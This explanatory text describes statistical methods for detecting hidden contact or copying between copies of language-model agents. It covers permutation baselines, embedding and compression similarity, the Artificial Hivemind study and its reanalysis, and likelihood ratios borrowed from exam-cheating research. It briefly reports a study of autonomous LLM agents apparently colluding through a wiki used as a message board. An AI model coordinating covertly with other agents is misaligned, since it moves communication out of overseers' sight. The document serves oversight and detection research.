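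Yuan and Shou give the example of bacterial cultures that grow exponentially in separate tubes. Their sizes are correlated over time although neither affects the other. In the zebrafish data, even speed and alignment from different videos were positively correlated.

An investigator could subtract an estimated trend, but this works only if the estimate has the right shape. Shuffling blocks of rounds preserves short-term repetition within each block but not a trend over the whole run. Swapping whole runs between groups preserves the trend without having to estimate it, but requires several groups that did the same task under the same conditions.

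The same principle determines what counts as one observation. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), pairs of agents played ten-round games with payoffs on ten different scales. To test whether the scale affected cooperation, the study shuffled the scale labels among whole pairs. Shuffling them among individual agents could have given two partners different scales and would have made false positives more likely.

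Zheng, Luo and Luu applied this principle to larger groups in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026). Each run had eight copies of a Qwen model, which answered a short personality questionnaire at the start and end. In one scenario, the copies discussed a community budget for 30 rounds in eight runs and had no discussion in five others. The answers changed more in every run with discussion than in any run without it. There are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five, and the recorded division was the most extreme, so p was 1/1,287, or 0.0008. Treating all 104 copies as separate observations would have exaggerated the evidence, because copies that have talked to one another don't vary independently.

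Zheng and colleagues also tested copies that wrote a similar amount alone. Their questionnaire answers changed too, and the difference between these copies and the ones that talked was not statistically significant (p = 0.14 in one scenario and 0.39 in the other). Much of the change may therefore have come from writing at length rather than from talking with partners.

### Answers that share a prompt or a persona

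Responses are nested when several of them share a prompt or a persona. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (Helm and Priebe, 2026) shows that standard tests can fail badly on such data. In the surveys it studies, a model plays many shoppers, each with an invented age, job and income, and says whether it is interested in a product. Every shopper gets the same set of paraphrased prompts.

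To measure false positives, Helm and Priebe divided 50 paraphrases of a wish to buy sneakers into two sets and tested whether shoppers preferred one set to the other. Both sets described the same product, so a valid test at the 5% level should have detected a preference about 5% of the time. The sign test counts how many shoppers favored each set. With 50 shoppers, its false-positive rate was between 31% and 72% for nine of the ten models. The tenth model always answered yes, so it never showed a preference.

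The sign test fails because a paraphrase that appeals to one simulated shopper tends to appeal to the others, so fifty shoppers who read the same five paraphrases do not provide fifty independent observations. Adding shoppers makes the problem worse, because the test becomes sensitive enough to detect accidental differences between the two sets of paraphrases.

Helm and Priebe's permutation test first averages over shoppers, which leaves one difference for each paraphrase position. It then randomly reverses the signs of these differences, since the two labels are interchangeable under the null model. With 50 shoppers, this test had false-positive rates of 2% to 8% for the same nine models.

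The number of paraphrases limits how small the p-value can be. With five paraphrases, the five differences have 2⁵ = 32 possible sign patterns. Reversing every sign leaves the size of the average unchanged, so an exact two-sided p-value cannot be below 2/32, or 0.0625. Helm and Priebe nevertheless report significant results at the 5% level with five paraphrases. Their published algorithm estimates the p-value from random sign patterns and does not add one to the counts, so its estimates can fall below 0.0625 by chance, which may explain those results. Their advice to use a fixed budget for more paraphrases, rather than more repetitions of each, also follows from this limit.

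A test of agreement between copies must also limit which agents it swaps. If pairs of agents worked from different paraphrases of a task, the test can swap partners only between pairs that had the same paraphrase. If some agents had a nurse persona and others an engineer persona, it can swap an agent only with another that had the same persona.

### Selecting the data without the labels

A permutation test is also invalid if the labels it shuffles were used to select its data. Murtuza initially made this mistake when analysing the logs of a small German wiki for *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). Thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models had used the wiki as a message board for about six weeks in 2026.

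Murtuza looked for pairs of edits to the same page within a set period and counted those by two different agents. He then shuffled the agents' names and compared the new count with the original. However, his program had kept only pairs by different agents, so all 2,286,667 pairs counted as cross-agent in the recorded data, and shuffling the names could only lower the total. The p-value was 0.0005, and it would have been equally low whatever the agents had done. Murtuza noticed the error because the number of cross-agent pairs equaled the total number of pairs in the test.

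When Murtuza selected pairs without regard to who had made the edits, the result reversed, and edits close together in time came from the same agent more often than the shuffled names predicted (p < 0.001). Yet the agents were certainly in contact, since he classified 4,320 edits, 31.6% of those he analysed, as messages between agents. An agent that posts several times in a row puts its own edits side by side, and shuffling names across all the edits breaks up these runs. The count of cross-agent pairs was therefore a poor measure of communication, even with a correct permutation test.

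### Riedl's groups of ten

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) applied several null models to one experiment and got conflicting results. Each group had ten copies of GPT-4.1 at temperature 1. In every round, each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see one another's guesses, and they did not know the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten raised their guesses by one, the total rose by ten, so agents that responded identically tended to overshoot the target in both directions.

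There were 600 groups, 200 in each of three conditions. In the Plain condition, the agents received only the game instructions. In the Persona condition, each agent also had an invented biography. In the third condition, which Riedl calls ToM (for "theory of mind"), agents had biographies and were also told to think about what others might guess. All the prompts recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.

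Riedl measured synergy rather than agreement. Synergy is information about what happens next that two agents' guesses provide together but neither provides alone. For example, the next round might depend on whether two agents had guessed on the same side of an equal share of the target or on opposite sides, in which case one guess alone would not help predict it. His measure of "emergence capacity" is the typical synergy between two agents' current guesses and their next ones. To calculate it, he sorted the guesses into two bins by their distance from an equal share, and used three bins as a check. Estimates of synergy from short records tend to be too high, so he needed a baseline to tell whether there was any synergy at all.

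One baseline comes from the row shuffle, which randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the ten agents. This breaks any link between an agent's guesses in different rounds, including any stable role, such as always guessing low. It keeps the set of guesses in each round and the order of the rounds.

The paper describes the other shuffle, the column shuffle, in two incompatible ways. In the main text, it shifts the agents' sequences in time, which preserves each agent's own pattern but breaks the alignment between agents. In the appendix, it cuts the record into blocks of rounds (two rounds long in the main analysis) and rearranges the blocks in the same order for all agents, so the guesses from each round stay together. The invented record below shows the difference for two agents over four rounds.

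| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Rounds with equal guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 25, 12, 6, 9 | 25, 12, 7, 9 | 3 |
| Row shuffle | 25, 12, 7, 9 | 25, 12, 6, 9 | 3 |
| Column-block shuffle (appendix) | 6, 9, 25, 12 | 7, 9, 25, 12 | 3 |
| Shifting agent 2 by one round (main text) | 25, 12, 6, 9 | 9, 25, 12, 7 | 0 |

The column-block shuffle destroys dependence between rounds in different blocks, such as a trend or gradual adaptation to feedback. It keeps the order of rounds within each block and the alignment between agents within each round. Only the version in the main text would break that alignment. If Riedl used the procedure in the appendix, an excess over its baseline is evidence of structure over time, but does not by itself show that agents were aligned in the same round. Neither the row shuffle nor the column-block shuffle could test for excess agreement within rounds, because both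 leave the agreement rate unchanged.

The rounds are not exchangeable either, because an agent that uses binary search makes large changes at first and smaller ones later. Riedl therefore removed a linear time trend from each agent's guesses before using the column-block shuffle. But binary search roughly halves the step size each time, so a straight line fits the guesses poorly.

For a stricter comparison, Riedl simulated an agent that follows binary search mechanically. Ten such agents always make the same guess, so their total is a multiple of ten, and they usually swing between too high and too low without reaching the target. He used this simulation to estimate how a group would behave if its members only followed the feedback, and analysed how far the real guesses departed from the simulated ones.

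Switching between these two adjustments reverses the result of the three-bin analysis of emergence capacity. The table gives p-values for the hypothesis that synergy exceeds the baseline.

| | After removing linear trends | Against the simulated agent |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.005 | 0.948 |
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| ToM | 0.991 | 0.025 |

With linear trends removed, the groups show synergy overall and in every condition except ToM. Against the simulated agent, they no longer show synergy overall, and ToM is the only condition that passes. A p-value as high as 0.999 means synergy in the Plain groups tended to fall below the baseline.

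Riedl regards the simulated agent as the better test because it accounts for what agents do when they merely follow the feedback. He attributes the 0.991 for ToM to sparse data and a wide baseline distribution. His account is plausible, since the simulation describes binary search better than a straight line does. However, the ToM result is not strong, because it is the lowest of three p-values and a Bonferroni correction for three conditions would raise it from 0.025 to 0.075. The simulated agent is also deterministic, while copies of GPT-4.1 at temperature 1 vary even with the same feedback.

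The other main measure, which compares how well the group's total error predicts its own next value with how well the agents' separate guesses predict that value, gave a more favourable result. Over all 600 groups, it stayed above its baseline even after the adjustment for the simulated agent. But in the main analysis, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05 on this measure, so the finding depends on combining many groups with small effects.

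*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) lists the comparison with the simulated agent among the checks that support the original results. For emergence capacity with three bins, the comparison supports those results only in the ToM condition.

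## How can a baseline be set when the answers are free-form text?

Two copies of a model almost never write the same paragraph, even when they make the same point. If they had a 95% chance of choosing the same word at every step, their 200-word answers would match in full about once in 28,500 attempts. Under exact matching, agreement would be near zero for both suspected and isolated copies, so comparing them would reveal little.

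Researchers replace exact matching in two ways. They can group the answers by meaning and count two answers as the same if they are in the same group. Or they can have a program score how similar two texts are, then compare average scores or count the pairs above a threshold. Either method changes both the observed agreement and the baseline.

### Sorting answers into meanings

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked each of 15 models 50 times for a metaphor about time. A language model then recorded what each answer compared time to. Only 118 of the 280,875 possible pairs of answers (0.04%) were identical. But 604 of the 750 answers compared time to a river, so in about 65% of pairs both answers used that image.

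The result also depends on how fine the categories are. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 73% of pairs used the same image. Counting oceans and tides as rivers would raise this only to 74%, but a finer rule could lower it much more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the river answers made 49 different points about time, but some points were more common than others, so the variety was about the same as with 15 equally common points. If each answer made just one of 15 equally common points, requiring both the same image and the same point would lower agreement to about 5%.

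Answers that contain several ideas need a separate rule for what counts as agreement. In the same data, 132 answers offered several metaphors instead of one. If two answers count as agreeing whenever they share any metaphor, a copy that lists ten will agree with almost every other copy.

An invented example shows how the rule affects both sides of the comparison. A model compares time to a river, a thief or a weaver with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and has ten equally likely wordings for each image. Copy 2 reads copy 1's answer. In 20% of cases, it reuses copy 1's image and picks a wording at random. Otherwise, it answers independently.

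| Rule for sameness | Isolated copies | Copies in contact | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same wording | 5.4% | 6.3% | 0.9 points |
| Same image | 54.0% | 63.2% | 9.2 points |
| Same kind of image (water or person) | 58.0% | 66.4% | 8.4 points |
| Any metaphor for time | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

The best rule depends on which link the investigator suspects. If copy 2 repeated copy 1's exact words in those 20% of cases, the excess would be 18.9 points under the same-wording rule and still 9.2 points under the same-image rule.

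### Scoring similarity with embeddings

A similarity score avoids the need for categories. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that texts with similar content tend to get similar lists. If u and v are the embeddings of two texts, the usual score is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + u₃v₃ + …) / (length of u × length of v)

where the length of an embedding is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The baseline is then the average score between isolated copies, or the share of isolated pairs above a threshold.

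An embedding similarity score has no natural cut-off for "the same answer", and its scale depends on the embedding model. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured how similar each model's metaphors were to one another, the average was 0.805 with an OpenAI embedding model and 0.831 with one from Google. An investigator who used one embedding model for the suspected copies and the other for the reruns could find a false excess or deficit of nearly 0.03.

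### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, used embeddings to measure how similar language models' answers are. They selected 26,070 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a joke, from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and used 100 of them to compare models. Three people checked each of the 100 prompts, and for 89 of them, at least two of the three judged the prompt to be open-ended.

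Jiang and colleagues ran more than 70 models and reported 25 of them in the main results. Each model answered each prompt 50 times at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. For every model and prompt, they averaged the similarity over all pairs of the 50 answers. The average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models in Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine-word motto for a social media page.

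For comparison, they paired answers at random from the whole collection, so the answers in most pairs were to different prompts. These pairs had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, so a score of 0.8 looks very high against that baseline.

An investigator who suspects contact between copies can use the single-model figures as a baseline, because they come from separate runs on the same prompt. A score of 0.8 between answers from two agents on the same model would be unremarkable on most of these prompts.

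The reruns used to set the baseline also have to use the same prompt wording. In another test with 42 models, Jiang and colleagues rephrased 30 of the prompts in four ways each. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings of the same request. Reruns with a paraphrased prompt would therefore have set the baseline about 0.04 too low.

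### Same prompt, different ideas

Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to unrelated prompts are too easy a comparison. For example, a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen share no topic, vocabulary or format. Answers to the same question will be more alike than that, even if their ideas differ. Permutation tests that swap answers across prompts have the same flaw.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief. They used answers that Jiang and colleagues had shared from 43 of the original models. To identify different ideas, they had an algorithm group the answers to 50 prompts by their embeddings, then compared answers from different groups. Because this method uses the embeddings both to define the ideas and to measure similarity, they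 also had Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers to each of 15 prompts and assign each answer one core idea.

| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to Claude | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, same model (Jiang and colleagues) | | 81% | 61% |

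Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8. The score is a weak guide to whether two answers share an idea. A pair can pass the 0.8 threshold even if one answer is about a river and the other about a thief. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared a pair of answers that shared an idea with a pair that didn't, the same-idea pair had the higher similarity only about 73% of the time on a typical prompt.

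With the grouping algorithm, the typical similarity between different ideas also varied by prompt, from 0.26 on one to 0.90 on another. A fixed threshold of 0.8 is very strict for the first prompt and almost meaningless for the second, so each prompt needs its own baseline.

An excess remains. The original same-prompt pairs passed 0.8 about 1.9 times as often as pairs from different groups, and 3.1 times as often as pairs to which Claude assigned different ideas. The excess also puts a rough lower limit on how often answers share an idea. Even if every same-idea pair scored above 0.8, the share of pairs with a common idea would have to be

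(share of all pairs above 0.8 − share of different-idea pairs above 0.8) / (1 − share of different-idea pairs above 0.8)

This has the same form as the chance-corrected score, and it gives 43% for the grouping algorithm and 52% for Claude's labels.

These limits and the ratios behind them are approximate, because the two sets of pairs differ in more than their ideas. The 61% comes from answers by one model at a time, using min-p sampling to increase variety, while the different-idea pairs come from the pooled answers of 43 models. Jiang and colleagues also describe the 61% as a share of pairs, but the accompanying chart appears to count prompts by their average similarity. If so, the ratios compare averages with individual pairs.

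### What the reanalysis leaves standing

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original study's best-known example, in which Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time from 25 models formed two clusters, one about rivers and a smaller one about weaving. The evidence for these clusters was a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. In the reanalysis, such plots captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in new answers on 12 topics, and three clustering methods found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic. Of the 43 models' original answers about time, 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% weaving. Time was also a favourable choice, since a single model's answers were more alike on it than on any of the other 11 topics.

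This corrects the description, but the answers are not diverse. One image still appears in nine out of ten answers. As in the original finding, the new answers from one model to one prompt have an average similarity of about 0.8.

Another of the original measures has no baseline. For each prompt, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers among the 1,250 from 25 models and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if each model wrote in its own way. If the 50 answers were drawn at random, each model would be missing with probability 0.125, so the expected count would be 25 × 0.875 = 21.9. Schaeffer and colleagues note that 8 is between these two values, and that nobody has worked out what count to expect from 25 models that differ.

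Jiang and colleagues also argued that preserving variety requires changes to training, because min-p sampling left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, and that changing the prompt does increase it on several measures. The size of the effect depends on how they treat answers that the labelling model could not classify. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share fell by about 14 percentage points among classifiable answers and by about 20 points among all answers. The share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. A rule for deciding whether answers are the same must therefore specify in advance how to treat those that cannot be classified.

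Human answers to the same prompts are missing. Jiang and colleagues worry that models will narrow human expression, which would require models to be less varied than people. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model's preference for that image could accurately reflect human writing. Ballestero and colleagues had a human baseline for one-word answers, and people agreed much less often than copies of a model did. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect longer answers from people for three prompts, but they suspected that language models had written most of the answers and did not use them.

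Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a separate reply. They list as limitations that embeddings may miss some creative variation and that the division into rivers and weavers may be too simple. The lack of human answers does not matter for detecting contact between copies, because isolated reruns provide that baseline.

### Shuffling the bytes of a response

Permutation can also provide a control for text similarity. Tieman and Markou used it in their comparison of how models write and how they fail. They collected 50 answers from each model to the same 100 prompts that Jiang and colleagues had used, and measured similarity by compression. A compression program stores repeated patterns briefly, so two texts with patterns in common take less space together than separately. If C(x) and C(y) are the compressed sizes of two texts, and C(xy) is the compressed size of one followed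 by the other, the distance between them is

distance = [C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y)

Suppose two texts compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together. The distance between them is (700 − 400) / 500 = 0.6. If the first text added nothing to the second, the two together would take 500 bytes and the distance would be 0.2.

This distance depends partly on which characters the texts contain and how often. To separate this effect from that of character order, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer 20 times and recalculated the distances. A byte is the unit in which a computer stores text, one per letter in plain English. Shuffling preserves an answer's length and how often each byte occurs, but destroys words and grammar. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same bytes, so they are indistinguishable after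 shuffling.

For each prompt, they then fitted a straight line that predicts the original distance between two models from the shuffled one. The residual is the part of the distance that depends on order. For example, two pairs of models had almost the same original distance, 0.675 and 0.678, but the first pair was closer than the line predicted (−0.047) and the second was slightly further apart (+0.013).

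The control reversed one of their results. Without it, models at a greater distance shared slightly more wrong answers than chance predicted, with an average correlation of +0.10 after adjusting for ability. The correlation was −0.15 when only the part that depends on order was counted.

The shuffled baseline assumes that every order of a response's bytes is equally likely. No real text fits this assumption, because any two people who write English share words and grammar. Agreement above the baseline therefore cannot be evidence that the copies were in contact. An investigator also can't combine this baseline with sorting responses by meaning, because shuffled text has no meaning.

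Like embedding scores, compression distances have no common scale. For the same sample of answers, the average distance was 0.67 with one compression program and 0.93 with another, although both ranked the pairs of models in much the same order.

### Shuffling responses between two prompts

Other permutation tests keep each response intact and shuffle the labels that record which prompt it answered. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), use such a test to find out whether a change to a prompt alters a model's behaviour:

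1. Draw k responses to the original prompt and k to the changed one.
2. Calculate the similarity of every pair of responses to the original prompt, and of every pair with one response from each prompt.
3. Measure how far these two sets of similarities differ.
4. Pool all 2k responses, divide them at random into two sets of k, and recalculate the difference. Repeat this many times to obtain a p-value.

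The null model is that both prompts give the same probability to every response. The test assumes that all the responses are independent draws, so it cannot test whether they are. Suppose copy 1 answers a prompt 50 times, giving A 35 times, B 10 times and C 5 times, and copy 2 repeats every answer. Two of copy 1's answers match 53.1% of the time, and an answer from each copy matches 54% of the time. Most random divisions of the 100 answers into two sets produce a larger difference between the sets, so the p-value is high despite the copying. Changing which answers are paired, as in the earlier permutation tests, would reveal the link.

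The opposite error is also possible. Two copies with different instructions may favour different answers, and the test will then give a low p-value even though the copies never communicated.

The test can still help when an investigator compares the suspected agents' answers with isolated reruns. This comparison can detect messages that lead every pair of agents to the same answer, which swapping partners cannot. Using only one answer from each group of agents keeps the observations independent. A low p-value would show that the two sets of answers differ, but a mismatched setting could also cause the difference.

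A high p-value is weak evidence that two sets are alike. In one demonstration by Rauba and colleagues, which used eight mostly small models and a false-positive rate of 5%, the test detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have affected the output. The lowest of these rates are no better than chance. The test also misses any difference that the similarity score does not capture.

### Fixing the rule before the comparison

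An investigator who has suspected agents' answers and isolated reruns can compare them as follows:

1. Decide what kind of agreement matters, such as the same wording, idea or decision. Write down the rule, including how to treat answers with several ideas and answers that fit no category.
2. Try out the rule on isolated answers set aside for this purpose, and settle any threshold there. Do not change the rule after looking at the suspected agents' answers, since it would be easy to pick the version that gives the largest excess.
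3. Mix the remaining isolated answers with the suspected agents' answers in random order. Remove names, dates and anything else that shows where an answer came from.
4. Have a person or a language model apply the rule to the whole mixture. If the rule uses a similarity score, use one embedding model throughout.
5. Check the sorting. Include some answers twice to see whether they get the same label, and have someone else sort a sample independently.
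6. Reveal the sources, and calculate agreement in the same way for both sets, one prompt at a time.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran similar checks on their labels for the time metaphors. A second instance of the labelling model was given only the text. For 100 of 100 new answers and 96 of 100 original ones, it named an image that the first instance had also recorded. Both instances were the same model, so they could still have made the same mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues also advise against asking a language model to rate how similar two answers are, because the ratings change with the wording of the request. Naming the idea in each answer is safer, since a reader can check the label against the text.

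The sorting can be imperfect as long as its error rates are the same for both sets. Suppose that isolated copies express the same idea 54% of the time and the suspected agents 63.2%. The sorter correctly matches 90% of the pairs that share an idea and wrongly matches 20% of those that don't. Measured agreement is then 57.8% for the isolated copies and 64.2% for the agents. The errors reduce the excess from 9.2 points to 6.4, but if the two true rates were equal, the measured rates would be equal too.

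If the sorter knows which answers come from the suspected agents, the sorter's error rates may differ between those answers and the baseline answers. Suppose the agents had no contact and also agree 54% of the time, but the sorter expects them to agree and wrongly matches 30% of their different ideas instead of 20%. Their measured agreement is then 62.4%, 4.6 points above the baseline.

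## How large must the excess be, and how many runs does it take?

After sorting the answers and measuring a baseline, an investigator has an excess, such as 11 percentage points. The investigator then needs the baseline to judge how strong a link this indicates, and the number of pairs and reruns to judge whether it could be luck.

### The score as a rate of copying

In the simplest model of contact, copy 2 repeats copy 1's answer with probability λ and otherwise draws its own. If the baseline is b,

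observed agreement = λ + (1 − λ) × b

Subtracting b from both sides leaves λ(1 − b) on the right, so

(observed agreement − b) / (1 − b) = λ

The left side is the chance-corrected score, so under this model the score is the share of answers that copy 2 repeated. If pairs agree 65% of the time on the three-answer question, where the baseline is 54%, λ is 0.11 / 0.46 = 0.24. The same 11 points above a baseline of 80% would give λ = 0.55.

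*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) uses this model to find websites that copy data from one another. A λ of 0.24 could mean that every pair copies 24% of the time, or that 24% of pairs copy everything and the rest copy nothing. Asking each pair several questions would distinguish the two cases, because in the second case the copying pairs would agree on every question.

Two agents may also get a shared answer from a third party. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) counts two sources as copying if both take data from a common origin. Suppose an isolated copy of the model wrote a file, and each of two agents independently takes its answer from that file with probability μ. The file links the agents only when both use it, so the score is μ². A score of 0.24 would mean each agent used the file 49% of the time.

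When the copying rate λ varies between questions, the overall score gives more weight to questions with low baselines. Suppose copy 2 repeats copy 1's answer 60% of the time on hard questions, where the baseline is 54%, and never on easy ones, where the baseline is 92%. With equal numbers of each, the average copying rate is 30%, but the score is 0.51. The score can also be positive without any copying, as in the earlier example, where a shared hint produced a score of 0.21 with no message between the copies.

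### Error in the baseline

With n independent pairs and a baseline known exactly, the test statistic is

z = (observed agreement − b) / √(b(1 − b)/n)

If 65 of 100 pairs agree and b is 0.54, z is 0.11 / 0.050 = 2.2, and an excess that large would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. But the investigator usually has to estimate b. If the 54% comes from 100 fresh pairs of isolated runs, it has as much chance error as the observed rate. The standard error then rises to 0.070, z falls to 1.6, and the p-value becomes about 0.06, above the usual 5% threshold.

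A hundred fresh pairs take 200 runs. The estimator that compares every run with every other gets more out of the same runs:

| Source of the 54% baseline | z for 65 agreements in 100 pairs |
|---|---|
| Known exactly | 2.2 |
| 1,000 runs, all pairs | 2.1 |
| 200 runs, all pairs | 1.8 |
| 200 runs, 100 separate pairs | 1.6 |
| 50 runs, all pairs | 1.3 |

If the suspected pairs answered many different questions, the errors in the separate baselines partly cancel when the baselines are averaged. Ten runs on each of 100 questions give an average baseline with almost as little error as the baseline from 1,000 runs on a single question.

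### How many pairs a given link requires

Putting the copying model into the formula for a known baseline gives an expected test statistic of

λ × √(n(1 − b)/b)

Halving λ quadruples the number of pairs needed to keep the same expected z. Raising the baseline from 54% to 92% multiplies that number by about ten. The table gives the approximate number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a link with a one-sided test at the 5% level, assuming the baseline is known.

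| Copying rate λ | Baseline 20% | Baseline 54% | Baseline 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 30 | 240 |
| 0.2 | 45 | 180 | 1,700 |
| 0.1 | 170 | 720 | 6,900 |

### The ceiling

Even perfect copying is hard to detect when isolated copies nearly always agree. Perfect copying makes every pair agree, but if each isolated pair agrees with probability b, then n isolated pairs all agree with probability bⁿ. This falls below 5% at three pairs for a baseline of 27%, five pairs for 54% (0.54⁵ = 0.046), and 36 pairs for 92%. These baselines are realistic, since self-agreement ranged from 27% to 92% across models in the naming experiment by Ballestero and colleagues.

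Copying in exams is also hard to detect when candidates get most questions right. Richmond and Roehner's *The detection of cheating in multiple choice examinations* (2015) simulated exams in which one pair of candidates copied almost everything, and counted the correct answers that each pair shared. The copying pair stood out when candidates got 50% or 80% of 62 questions right, but was hardly detectable when they got 90% right, even with 200 questions. On that 200-question exam, two honest candidates share 162 correct answers on average and the copying pair about 180. That gap is a little over three standard deviations, but 50 candidates form 1,225 pairs, so about one pair would show a gap that large by chance. Sunbul and Yormaz's *Effects of Test Level Discrimination and Difficulty on Answer-Copying Indices* found, in simulations with 10,000 examinees, that two standard copying statistics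 detected more copying as the test became harder.

An investigator who can choose the prompts should therefore pick ones on which isolated copies often disagree. Suppose isolated copies always agree on half of a set of 36 prompts and agree 84% of the time on the other half, which gives an average baseline of 92%. Agreement on the first half is no evidence that the suspected agents consulted each other. Agreement on all 18 prompts in the second half is significant at the 5% level by itself, since isolated copies would do this with probability 0.84¹⁸ = 0.043. The suspected agents must still have a reason to consult each other on the chosen prompts.

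The runs used to choose the prompts cannot also supply the baseline. If 100 prompts all have a true self-agreement of 54% and each gets 50 isolated runs, the ten prompts with the lowest estimates will average about 42% by chance. Agents with no contact would still agree 54% of the time on those ten, which would look like an excess of 12 points. Fresh runs on the ten prompts would correct the error.

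### Agreement on rare answers

The agreement rate counts every match equally, although a match on an unusual answer is stronger evidence. The likelihood ratio measures this. It is the probability of the observed answers if one copy copies the other, divided by their probability if both draw independently. Suppose both copies give an answer of probability p. Under full copying, copy 1 draws it with probability p and copy 2 repeats it. Under independence, the probability is p². The ratio is

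p / p² = 1/p

With a copying rate of λ, the ratio is 1 − λ + λ/p for a match and 1 − λ for two different answers.

| Answers | Full copying | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both A (p = 0.7) | 1.4 | 1.09 |
| Both B (p = 0.2) | 5 | 1.8 |
| Both C (p = 0.1) | 10 | 2.8 |
| Different | 0 | 0.8 |

The ratios of independent pairs multiply. Suppose 13 of 20 pairs agree, which is again 65%. If all 13 agree on A, the combined ratio for λ = 0.2 is 0.6, which slightly favours independence. If ten agree on A, two on B and one on C, the ratio is 4.3 in favour of copying. Kuai and colleagues similarly give more weight to matches that their baseline makes unlikely.

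Li, Dong and colleagues use an invented example to show that shared false answers are stronger evidence of copying than shared true ones. In it, ten sources list the capitals of five US states. Two inaccurate sources agree on four of the five capitals, and three of those shared answers are false, such as Miami for Florida. Each shared false answer multiplies the odds of copying by more than 45, and the probability that the two sources are independent falls from 80% to 0.004%. Two highly accurate sources also agree on four capitals, all of them correct, and the probability that they are independent is still 79%.

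That calculation assumes that false answers are spread evenly over 50 possibilities, which would be badly wrong for copies of one model. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time. A match on the wrong answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.8 = 1.25 for full copying over independence. Spreading the errors over 50 answers would give 62.5, which overstates the ratio by a factor of 50. The strength of the evidence depends on how rare the answer is among isolated runs of this model, whether or not the answer is true.

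Researchers who study exam copying treat rare answers differently depending on who could have copied from whom. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) compares two ways of calculating the chance of a match. The first averages over all the answers that both candidates might give. The second takes the supposed source's answers as fixed and calculates how likely the other candidate was to choose them. If two copies both answer C on three questions like the example, the first method gives 0.54³ = 0.16 and the second gives 0.1³ = 0.001. Romero and colleagues consider the second method suitable when one candidate is a known source, and the first when the two may have worked together.

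They also prove that if the answer probabilities are known, the most powerful test rejects independence when the number of matches is high. The proof covers only tests based on that number, so a test that also uses which answers matched could be stronger. But such a test depends more heavily on the estimated probabilities. In 50 isolated runs, an answer with a true probability of 10% will usually appear between 2 and 9 times, so the estimated likelihood ratio of full copying to independence for a match on that answer could range from 6 to 25. If the answer never appears, its estimated probability is zero and the ratio is infinite. It is safer to use the highest probability compatible with its absence, about 6% at the 95% confidence level, which gives a ratio of 17.

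In *The Lack of Robustness of a Statistic Based on the Neyman–Pearson Lemma*, Sinharay (2021) examines a likelihood-ratio statistic for detecting candidates who saw exam questions in advance. It is the most powerful statistic available when its assumptions hold, but it is not robust when they fail. Reporting the plain agreement rate next to a likelihood ratio is therefore worthwhile, since a verdict based on one or two rare answers may depend on how the investigator estimated those answers' probabilities.

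### Prior odds and incomplete records

A likelihood ratio changes the odds of copying but does not set them:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

Ten agents form 45 pairs. If exactly one pair is in contact and nothing indicates which, each pair starts with odds of 1 to 44. Under full copying, one match on C multiplies a pair's odds by 10, to 10 to 44, or a probability of 19%. A record showing that two agents could write to the same folder would raise that pair's starting odds, and proof that no path existed between them would reduce the odds to zero.

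The result also depends on the assumed copying rate. In an example by Dong and colleagues, two sources list the employers of five researchers, giving the same correct answer for three and different answers for the other two. Starting from even odds, Dong and colleagues calculate a 92% probability that the sources are independent. They state the copying rate as 0.2, but their arithmetic uses 0.8, which makes each disagreement strong evidence against copying. A rate of 0.2 would give a probability of about 56%. An investigator who does not know the copying rate should report the result for several values.

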